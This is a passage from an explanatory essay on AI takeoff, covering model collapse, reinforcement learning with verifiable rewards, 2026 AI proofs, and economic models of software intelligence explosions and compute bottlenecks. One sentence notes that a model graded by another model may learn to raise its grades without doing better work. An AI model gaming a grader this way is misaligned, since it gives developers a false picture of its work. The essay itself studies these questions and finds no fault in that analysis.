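The last way is to combine facts known to different experts. One expert might know where a person was born, and another what language people speak there. On questions that needed both facts, the model got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing strategies. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised its score to more than 60 percent. Some scientific discoveries combine facts in this way, so the ability could be valuable, but the model was much worse at it than at recalling the separate facts.

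*CHSM8* (2026) describes a later chess model, trained only to predict moves, that beat the Transcendence model by 163 wins to 7, with 30 draws, a difference of about 363 rating points. Much of that gap was to be expected, because the older model had learned only from players rated up to 1500. The researchers then trained copies of a related model further on the games of 14 individual players, ten of them current top players. All the copies stayed within 40 points of the original's strength. Training a model for a while on a champion's games seems mainly to change its style, with little effect on its strength.

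*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a chess model on positions very unlike its training data. The model consistently chose legal moves, and often good ones. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, it adapted its play to some extent but remained weaker than programs that search through possible continuations. Some of what it had learned was evidently general, but that knowledge didn't replace calculating moves in new positions.

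Together, the three methods could produce a system that knows every field and rarely makes mistakes, which might qualify as AGI. But most of these gains happen only once, because repeating the vote among the same people gives the same answer. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence of novel solutions beyond human experts, and Abreu and colleagues' framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. The strongest language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, but their developers also trained them by reward, so those proofs don't show what prediction can do alone.

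### Training on machine-written text

Dearnaley's new internet would be useful only if models could learn from text that other models wrote. The danger is model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as a decline in performance as developers train successive generations on more and more machine-made data. Collapse happens because each generation sees only a limited sample of the last one's output, the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training doesn't find the best version of the model.

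Sampling alone can do a lot of damage. Suppose an idea appears in one document in 10,000, and a model writes 10,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the idea is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If a successor model trains only on an earlier model's output, it cannot recover an idea missing from that output. Rare material disappears first, and this is the material a developer needs most when trying to exceed the best human work.

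*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that decline is unavoidable in a simple mathematical case, when each generation's data completely replaces the last. The data follow a bell curve with d effective dimensions, and each generation trains on at least n samples. After T generations, the expected distance from the original distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least:

1 − exp(−T²d ÷ (128πn))

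The T² means that damage grows faster than linearly with the number of generations. With 1,000 samples per dimension, however, the formula's minimum doesn't reach 0.63 until about 630 generations. The real damage could come much sooner, but the formula doesn't show that a developer would have problems after three or four generations.

Developers can keep human text in the training data, and doing so changes the result. *The Deterministic Horizon* finds that even 1 percent of real data makes a qualitative difference, though that doesn't mean 1 percent is enough for good performance. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies a type of model used to generate images, errors still built up over successive rounds of training when 10 percent of each round's data was fresh. The experiment used artificial data with ten dimensions, so the percentage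 may not apply to language.

Developers can also keep the human text and all earlier output, and add each generation's output to them. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a disagreement over whether this works. In one study of a version of this method, the error stopped rising after a while. Other researchers argue that accumulating data only delays collapse. Changes to training can also delay it. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that models tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing if training ignored the tokens they were already very confident about.

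Whether a model has collapsed also depends on what it is compared with. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as performing significantly worse than the model would have with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could improve in every generation and still count as collapsed. For takeoff, the relevant comparison is with the model's previous generation, since there is no natural text from an IQ-240 civilisation to train on instead.

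Dearnaley's agents would also revise and filter the training text, whereas in the simplest collapse experiments each model trains on an unfiltered sample of its predecessor's output. A developer could have the agents spend days on each document, check one another's work and discard most of it. The next model would then learn to produce in one pass what had taken its predecessor many passes, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from moves that its search had improved. This works only if somebody can tell the better text from the worse. The rules settle that in Go, but a group of agents judging their own essays on economics might agree on the same mistakes. In a postscript, Dearnaley made an exception for fields where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and perhaps coding, and thought models might become far superhuman there long before they did in the rest of science.

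## What reinforcement learning adds to a model that began by imitating

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer even when it can't find one. A developer can then let a model try problems and reinforce the methods that worked, without needing text by authors smarter than the model. Developers built the strongest systems of 2026 by applying this training to models that had first learned to imitate human text. If the training creates new abilities, developers can keep improving models by adding computing power after human text runs out. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model still limits what the trained model can do.

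### How training by reward works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, repeats a simple loop:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on tests.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely and failed ones less likely.

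In GRPO, a widely used version, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a dead zone in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, because the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

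This is why it matters that the model starts with human text. If it solves a problem with probability p, a group of n attempts contains at least one success with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 57 percent when p is 10 percent, but only 0.8 percent when p is 0.1 percent. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of writing a particular ten-token answer. AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because one side wins every game of Go, however badly both sides play. A model working on a mathematics problem has no equally weak opponent to beat, so it must produce a correct answer to earn a reward.

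### How rare can a success be?

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small language models that had learned text puzzles from 9 million games by a scripted player. In these puzzles, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams. A few chests have had their locks changed, and only a hammer opens them. A good player tries a reliable key twice and then switches to the hammer. The researchers varied how often the games showed this switch, then trained the models with reinforcement learning.

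When the switch appeared in one of every 23 relevant decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs did. Training made the switch rarer because it kept rewarding the key, which usually worked. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine rules tested, 138 for none, and only 19 for some.

The expected number of groups containing a successful switch, counted over the whole run, predicted fairly well whether the model would learn it. A run had even odds of learning the switch with about 35 such groups, a one in ten chance with 10, and a nine in ten chance with 80. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before. A switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for even odds.

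So a developer with enough compute can use reinforcement learning to develop abilities that the base model shows only very rarely. These abilities may also appear suddenly, since a moderately larger budget can make the difference between learning nothing and learning a general skill. The models had at most 85 million weights and played one kind of game, so the thresholds probably don't carry over to large systems. But large systems should still need some successes to learn from, because that requirement follows from how the algorithm works.

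### Does reward create ability or bring it out?

To find out whether an ability is new, researchers have to know what the base model could already do. A single attempt at each problem is a poor guide, because a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will usually fail at the first attempt but has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

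*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with reward-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Each model had several attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The reward-trained versions did better when the number of attempts was small. As it rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them.

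In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, was trained by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. The share of training problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 9.9 to 42.5 percent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 67.2 to 64.3 percent. In another comparison, on 30 problems from a 2024 American school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

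An average can rise while coverage falls because training concentrates on what already works. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10 percent of the time and problem B 1 percent of the time. Training raises the success rate on A to 90 percent but makes the approach needed for B less common, so the success rate on B drops to 0.01 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 percent, and average pass@256 falls from 96 to 51 percent.

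Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of the trained models was already present in the base models. They attribute this to starting from a model trained on human text. Reinforcement learning works because such a model makes sensible attempts, but attempts very different from human text are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training rarely moves the model towards a new way of reasoning. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

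Pass@k counts a right answer as a success even if the model reached it by bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had another model check the reasoning too. On this stricter measure, a reward-trained model with 32 billion weights beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. But lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts on 25 very hard problems from one test and found valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. They also saw the same crossing of the curves in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is hard.

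*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more convincing reason to interpret a falling curve cautiously. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't improve pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less varied. Most training goes to problems like this. The researchers found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

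They then trained only on problems with no successes. Their version of the algorithm didn't subtract the group average, so training on a group of wrong answers could still make those answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A model can therefore learn from failed attempts alone, since ruling out common mistakes can leave more room for a rare correct answer.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new ideas came from the teacher, and a developer whose model is already the best available would have to get them from people or from the model's own search.

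*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found both results in one set of experiments. Many-attempt scores usually fell in mathematics but rose sharply on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model could rarely solve. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24. Yet 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts is a small sample, so many of those strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than absent.

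| Experiment | One attempt, before → after | Many attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, competition mathematics | 9.9% → 42.5% | 67.2% → 64.3% (k = 256) |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 school competition, standard GRPO | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% (k = 256) |
| Chen and colleagues, same test, training concentrated on unsolved problems | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% → 63.3% (k = 256) |
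| Cheng and colleagues, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% (k = 1,024) |

The school competition has only 30 problems, so the many-attempt scores in the two middle rows correspond to 16, 14 and 19 problems solved. *What Broke & Why* (2026) used a similarly small test. Its base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its trained model solved 19, a result that led the team to cancel a longer training run. The report warns that a different recipe, with longer and more varied training, might do better. *KARL* (2026) reports gains for agents at every number of attempts, including on tasks the model had not solved before.

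Researchers also disagree about whether reward can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It found that trained models could handle more numbers and new forms of arithmetic expression. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to chain three to five subproblems only if they had first seen worked examples with two. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on familiar types of mathematics problem, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy.

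*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile some of these results. If a solution takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, the whole solution succeeds with probability:

qⁿ

On a 200-step problem, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will succeed less than once in a billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will succeed in 13 percent of attempts. Training on short problems could produce this improvement without teaching the model any new kind of step. Whether the result counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the improvement matters a lot for takeoff, because no developer can sample a billion long solutions to every problem and most can sample eight.

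The published experiments therefore show that ordinary, short reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already had, but they don't support a general rule that reinforcement learning only does that. Nearly all of them used open models with 32 billion weights or fewer, and leading developers don't publish the same comparison for their largest systems.

### How little each reward teaches

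A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome was predictable:

information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most 1 bit per attempt if the model succeeds half the time, and at most 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1 percent of the time. Suppose an attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Human text of the same length, at an average error of 2 bits per token, could supply 20,000 bits. Generating the attempt also adds about a third to the compute needed to train on it. With these round numbers, human text supplies roughly 27,000 times as much information per unit of compute as the reward does, even if the reward supplies the full 1 bit.

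The figure exaggerates the difference in value. Much of the information in text is trivial, such as which of two equivalent words an author picked. A reward concerns whether the reasoning worked, so one bit of it may be worth thousands of those trivial bits.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. An agent may write 10 million tokens over several days and still get one pass or fail at the end, so each result takes a thousand times as many tokens as in the example. A checker that scores intermediate steps would help, and proof checkers can do this, but the steps of founding a company are much harder to score. A person can often work out from one failed project what went wrong, and a learning algorithm that did the same would avoid much of this inefficiency. Without such an algorithm, training by reward may get slower and more expensive as the tasks become more like those of an AGI.

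### What the systems of 2026 achieved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems is whether their solutions always stay smooth or can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, ran roughly 10,000 agents and spent "millions of dollars".

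The agents reached the result about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first one. They produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, according to an OpenAI account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. That is 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 a second if all of them worked the whole time. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

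The agents had earlier work to draw on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been constructing blow-ups with an outside force for several years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been extending that work with AI, and Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how much OpenAI's proof owes to their work. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, which needs no outside force.

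In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless a very large class of problems thought to be hard is actually easy. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction. This is evidence against the idea that such systems only rearrange known arguments.

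The Riemann hypothesis states that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove it but, drawing on decades of human work, had raised the known minimum share of zeros on that line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. In October, an AI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have worked through that proof, which sets it apart from other recent ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

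Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. It is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day. Alpöge and Claude found the proof together. He says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to a summary of his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Navier–Stokes effort is therefore better evidence of what AI can do with little human guidance.

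ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an AI can learn in unfamiliar game-like environments, rather than its expert knowledge. The AI gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored below 1 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of new models in November reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result ARC Prize verified, and 70.3 percent with the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup.

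### Which ceilings are left

A system that begins with human text can now do intellectual work that the best people had failed to do, so training on human data does not hold such a system at human level in every field.

It is less clear how much of this success came from training by reward, how much from many parallel attempts, and how much from a reliable way to reject mistakes. The proofs don't settle the pass@k dispute, since nobody has published how the underlying base models do on the same problems. A base model seems very unlikely to have produced the Navier–Stokes proof in any practical number of attempts. But 10,000 agents that read and correct one another's work are also very different from one attempt by one trained model. Search made AlphaGo much stronger than its networks were alone, and the agents' combined work may have had a similar effect here.

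The kind of ceiling Dearnaley described also remains possible in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as fundamentally limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. Developers can have another model grade essays or business plans, but the model being trained may then learn to get higher grades without doing better work. No result from 2026 shows an AI exceeding the best humans at tasks such as running a large company over several years.

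ARC-AGI-3 also has exact scoring, so it doesn't fill that gap. But it does count against the claim that these models can handle only tasks that resemble their training data. Scores rose from below 1 percent to at least 70 percent in eight months, though developers knew what kind of test to prepare for.

### Is reward a thin layer over imitation?

Byrnes defended his claim about the importance of imitation in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, a February 2026 interview with podcast host Liron Shapira. The interview's chapter on reward training is titled "A 'Thin Layer' of Real Intelligence". On his account, a model has been trained on tens of thousands of human lifetimes' worth of data, and when it meets a situation similar to one in that data, it does the useful thing that people did next. He thinks human brains get their power from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model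 of the world.

He therefore expects language models to do worse the further a task is from anything people have written down or companies have paid experts to demonstrate. He no longer calls this a plateau. He points out that chess programs keep getting better at chess, and that language models can likewise keep improving without ever matching a brain in some respects.

Shapira disagreed. He had recently used AI agents for programming and found that they did in half an hour what would have taken him a weekend. He thought language models were on course to steadily surpass the brain without a new kind of algorithm, and that "novelty" was no longer a useful barrier if a model could program almost anything. Byrnes replied that there is so much code online that most programming tasks resemble something in the training data. He also conceded that, if he had been forced to guess earlier, he would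 have underestimated what language models could do.

The proofs came later that year, and they weaken his claim about novelty, because a new proof of a famous conjecture can't be in the training data. Byrnes could answer that mathematics is the most favourable field for a model trained with both imitation and reward, since it has an enormous human literature and an exact way to check proofs. That is reasonable, but it narrows his claim from novelty in general to novelty in fields with little to read and no quick way to test ideas.

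Even a small contribution from reinforcement learning can be decisive. Raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 percent might change few of a model's words, yet it makes a 200-step argument possible. Byrnes may be right that nearly all the steps came from people. But the speed of takeoff depends more on whether developers can keep getting more out of reinforcement learning, and the results of 2026 suggest that they can in fields where answers can be checked.

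The better argument for his view is that AI agents normally don't retain what they learn the way people do. An agent can work out the rules of a game during a session, but its weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it keeps what it learned only in notes or in its context window. People absorb a new field over months and build on it. Reinforcement learning can't replace this kind of learning in its usual form, because it happens before release, on tasks the developer chose.

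### Attempts to do without human data

The AlphaGo team dropped human games, and some researchers hope to do the same for language. *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, removed the human-written exercises. The same model wrote small programming puzzles and solved them. For example, it might have to work out what a program would output for a given input, or find an input that would produce a given output. Running the program showed whether the answer was correct.

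The model earned a reward for inventing puzzles that it could solve only sometimes:

reward for a puzzle = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

Puzzles that the model always or never solved earned no reward. This kept the puzzles near the limit of the model's ability, where it learns most from a group of attempts. On average, the trained models did better in mathematics and programming than comparable models that had practised on tens of thousands of human-selected problems, and larger models improved more.

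The "zero" refers only to the practice problems. Zhao and colleagues began with Qwen models already trained on a vast amount of human text and code. Their result shows that the supply of practice problems need not limit training by reward, at least in programming, but not that a model can acquire language, mathematics or general knowledge by reward alone.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data is running out as a source of progress and can't supply discoveries people haven't made. They say future agents should learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards taken from the world, such as exam results or measurements of health. Yue and colleagues also think repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they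 found.

The essay's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and generated about 100 million more. The human proofs were a tiny share of the total, but the system needed them to get started. The essay makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment, and many of the rewards it proposes arrive slowly. For example, an agent that gives health advice may wait months for a result.

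A general system trained by reinforcement learning from random weights would have to succeed at something by chance before it had any reward to learn from. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining* proposes a curriculum of artificial tasks, which might solve this problem by starting with tasks so easy that random attempts sometimes work. Nobody has yet shown that such a curriculum leads to anything like the general ability that models now get from text. There is still no language equivalent of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, and current language models learn from people first, as the original AlphaGo did.

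## When AI that improves AI speeds up and when it slows down

When AI does AI research, each improvement makes it a better researcher, which should bring the next improvement sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each one should also make the next harder to find. Economists have a simple model for working out which effect is stronger. It applies both to an AGI trained to imitate humans and to one designed from first principles, though with different numbers.

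### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a developer can get from a fixed stock of chips. Let L be the amount of research labour. The model adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = A^φ · L^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour raises that speed. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.6, doubling them raises the speed by about 50%, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a team of constant size improves software by the same percentage every year, and if φ is lower, that percentage shrinks as ideas get harder to find. In Bostrom's terms, L^λ is the optimization power, and a low φ means that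 recalcitrance rises quickly.

As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software also means more labour, because twice as efficient an AI can run twice as many copies on the same chips. L is then proportional to A, and with suitable units the equation becomes:

dA/dt = A^(φ+λ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(φ+λ−1). As software improves, this rate rises if φ + λ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

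Suppose A starts at 1 and φ + λ is 1.2. Solving the equation gives:

A = (1 − 0.2t)^(−5)

If φ + λ is 0.8, the solution is:

A = (1 + 0.2t)^5

| Time | A if φ+λ = 0.8 | A if φ+λ = 1 | A if φ+λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With a sum of 1.2, software reaches 32 times its starting level at t = 2.5 and infinity at t = 5. With a sum of 0.8, it doesn't reach 32 times its starting level until t = 5. The three paths are still close together at t = 1, so it would be hard to tell from early measurements which path an AI was on. One unit of time could be a month or several years, depending on how fast research goes at the start.

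The equation must stop describing real progress by the date it reaches infinity. Signals take time to cross a chip, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so real progress would fall below the curve and level off. How much the exponent matters depends on how much software can improve before it levels off. If the limit were a 32-fold improvement, a sum of 1.2 would reach it in half the time that 0.8 would take. If the limit were a millionfold improvement, a sum of 1.2 would reach it at t = 4.7 and a sum of 0.8 at t = 74.

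Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that some measures can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. For example, when an AI stops making mistakes on some kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability has only reached 100 percent.

He also observes that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. The developer gets more and more researchers of the same ability. Smarter researchers could make progress faster than the equation implies, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, as Chan and colleagues note.

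### Returns to software research

It is hard to measure φ and λ separately, so researchers usually estimate a ratio, the returns to software research:

r = λ ÷ (1 − φ)

Here, r is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. As long as φ is below 1, r is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. For example, if λ is 0.6, a φ of 0.6 gives an r of 1.5 and the accelerating path in the table, while a φ of 0.2 gives an r of 0.75 and the slowing path.

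In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) calculate how long successive software doublings would take if the first one after full automation took a month. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and if r never fell, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about 81 days. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to today's progress from software and hardware together. Even a loop that slows down could be alarming, because it would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

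Epoch AI estimated r for several fields by comparing how fast programs became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. For image recognition, the most relevant field, it measured effort by the number of people publishing papers and got 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the 1.4 and adjust it for what the image data leaves out:

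| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pre-training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer find easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns will worsen before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance of acceleration at about 60 percent. Several of the adjustments are rough guesses, and all of them are larger than the 0.2 gap between the final estimate and 1.

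The correction for hardware fits the history of the Transformer, whose advantage over older designs grew with compute. AI that improves AI on a fixed set of chips would miss such gains.

Newer estimates are similar. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though the 90 percent ranges for two of the areas extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation.

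Chan and colleagues average the three areas and use a λ of 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research. Most models assume that λ is at most 1. With Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of software progress, which automation would probably raise immediately.

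### When experiments need chips

So far the model has left out experiments. An AI company might have a million researchers full of ideas but enough compute to test only a few hundred of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore replace L in the growth equation with a combined input F, made up of labour L and research compute K:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

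Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is high, researchers can make up for having few experiments by choosing and designing them better, but if it is near zero, extra ideas are useless without extra experiments.

The condition for an explosion on fixed chips depends on σ. The last column applies this condition to the earlier accelerating case, where φ and λ are both 0.6, with compute and labour weighted equally.

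| Ease of replacing compute | Condition for an explosion | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so progress explodes |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.9, so it slows down |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.6, so it slows down |

When σ is below 1, compute puts a ceiling on F that no amount of labour can raise. An explosion then requires each improvement to make the next one easier, so that φ is above 1. But then a human research team of constant size would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

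The ceiling can still be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson works through a σ of about 0.83 and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If compute and labour have equal weight and start out equal, the most that extra labour can multiply F by is:

2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

This comes to 2 if σ is 0.5, 32 if it is 0.83 and 512 if it is 0.9. A bottleneck that rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense could therefore still let a year of progress happen in under two weeks, or it could make automation hardly matter, depending on small differences in σ.

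Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from AI companies' spending. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers will buy much more compute per researcher. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute.

Another version of the estimate uses the number of experiments instead of raw compute. As models grow, an experiment close to the size of the largest model needs more compute, so a company with ten times the research compute and ten times larger models can run no more of these experiments than before. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace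 experiments at all.

The two versions differ because one uses a price that fell relative to wages and the other uses a price that rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Measured by the price of raw compute, which was getting much cheaper relative to wages, this looks like switching to the cheaper input. Large experiments, however, were getting more expensive relative to wages, and companies that keep buying something as its price rises probably can't do without it.

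The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one published figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. This meant assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

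Ho and Whitfill get a pessimistic result even when σ is exactly 1. They use data on AI companies' inputs instead of counts of authors, and give compute about two thirds of the weight. They find that the bottleneck cuts the returns to labour by a factor of about three, to below 1.

Researchers may be able to avoid large experiments by extrapolating from small ones, which would let a company test many more ideas. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

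### Forethought's simulations

Davidson and Houlden's paper, published by the research group Forethought, simulates what happens after AI takes over all AI research at one company. At the start, 30 copies of the AI replace each human researcher. Each copy is as capable as the human and thinks 30 times as fast. The simulation holds compute fixed, sets σ to 1, and gives compute and labour equal weight.

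One way to estimate the initial speed-up is to put these numbers into the model. Faster thinking counts in full as extra labour, while extra copies partly duplicate each other's work:

30^0.5 × 30^(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 5.5 × 2.8 ≈ 15

Surveys of AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

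They also need to estimate a limit on how good software can get. They suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, compared with 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, they estimate that training could become 10² to 10⁶ times more efficient before it matched the brain. They add a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for doing better than the brain, for example through cleaner data or learning rules that biology can't implement. Multiplying the two factors gives a total possible gain of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. In the simulation, r declines steadily as software approaches the limit.

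| Progress, at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into a year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
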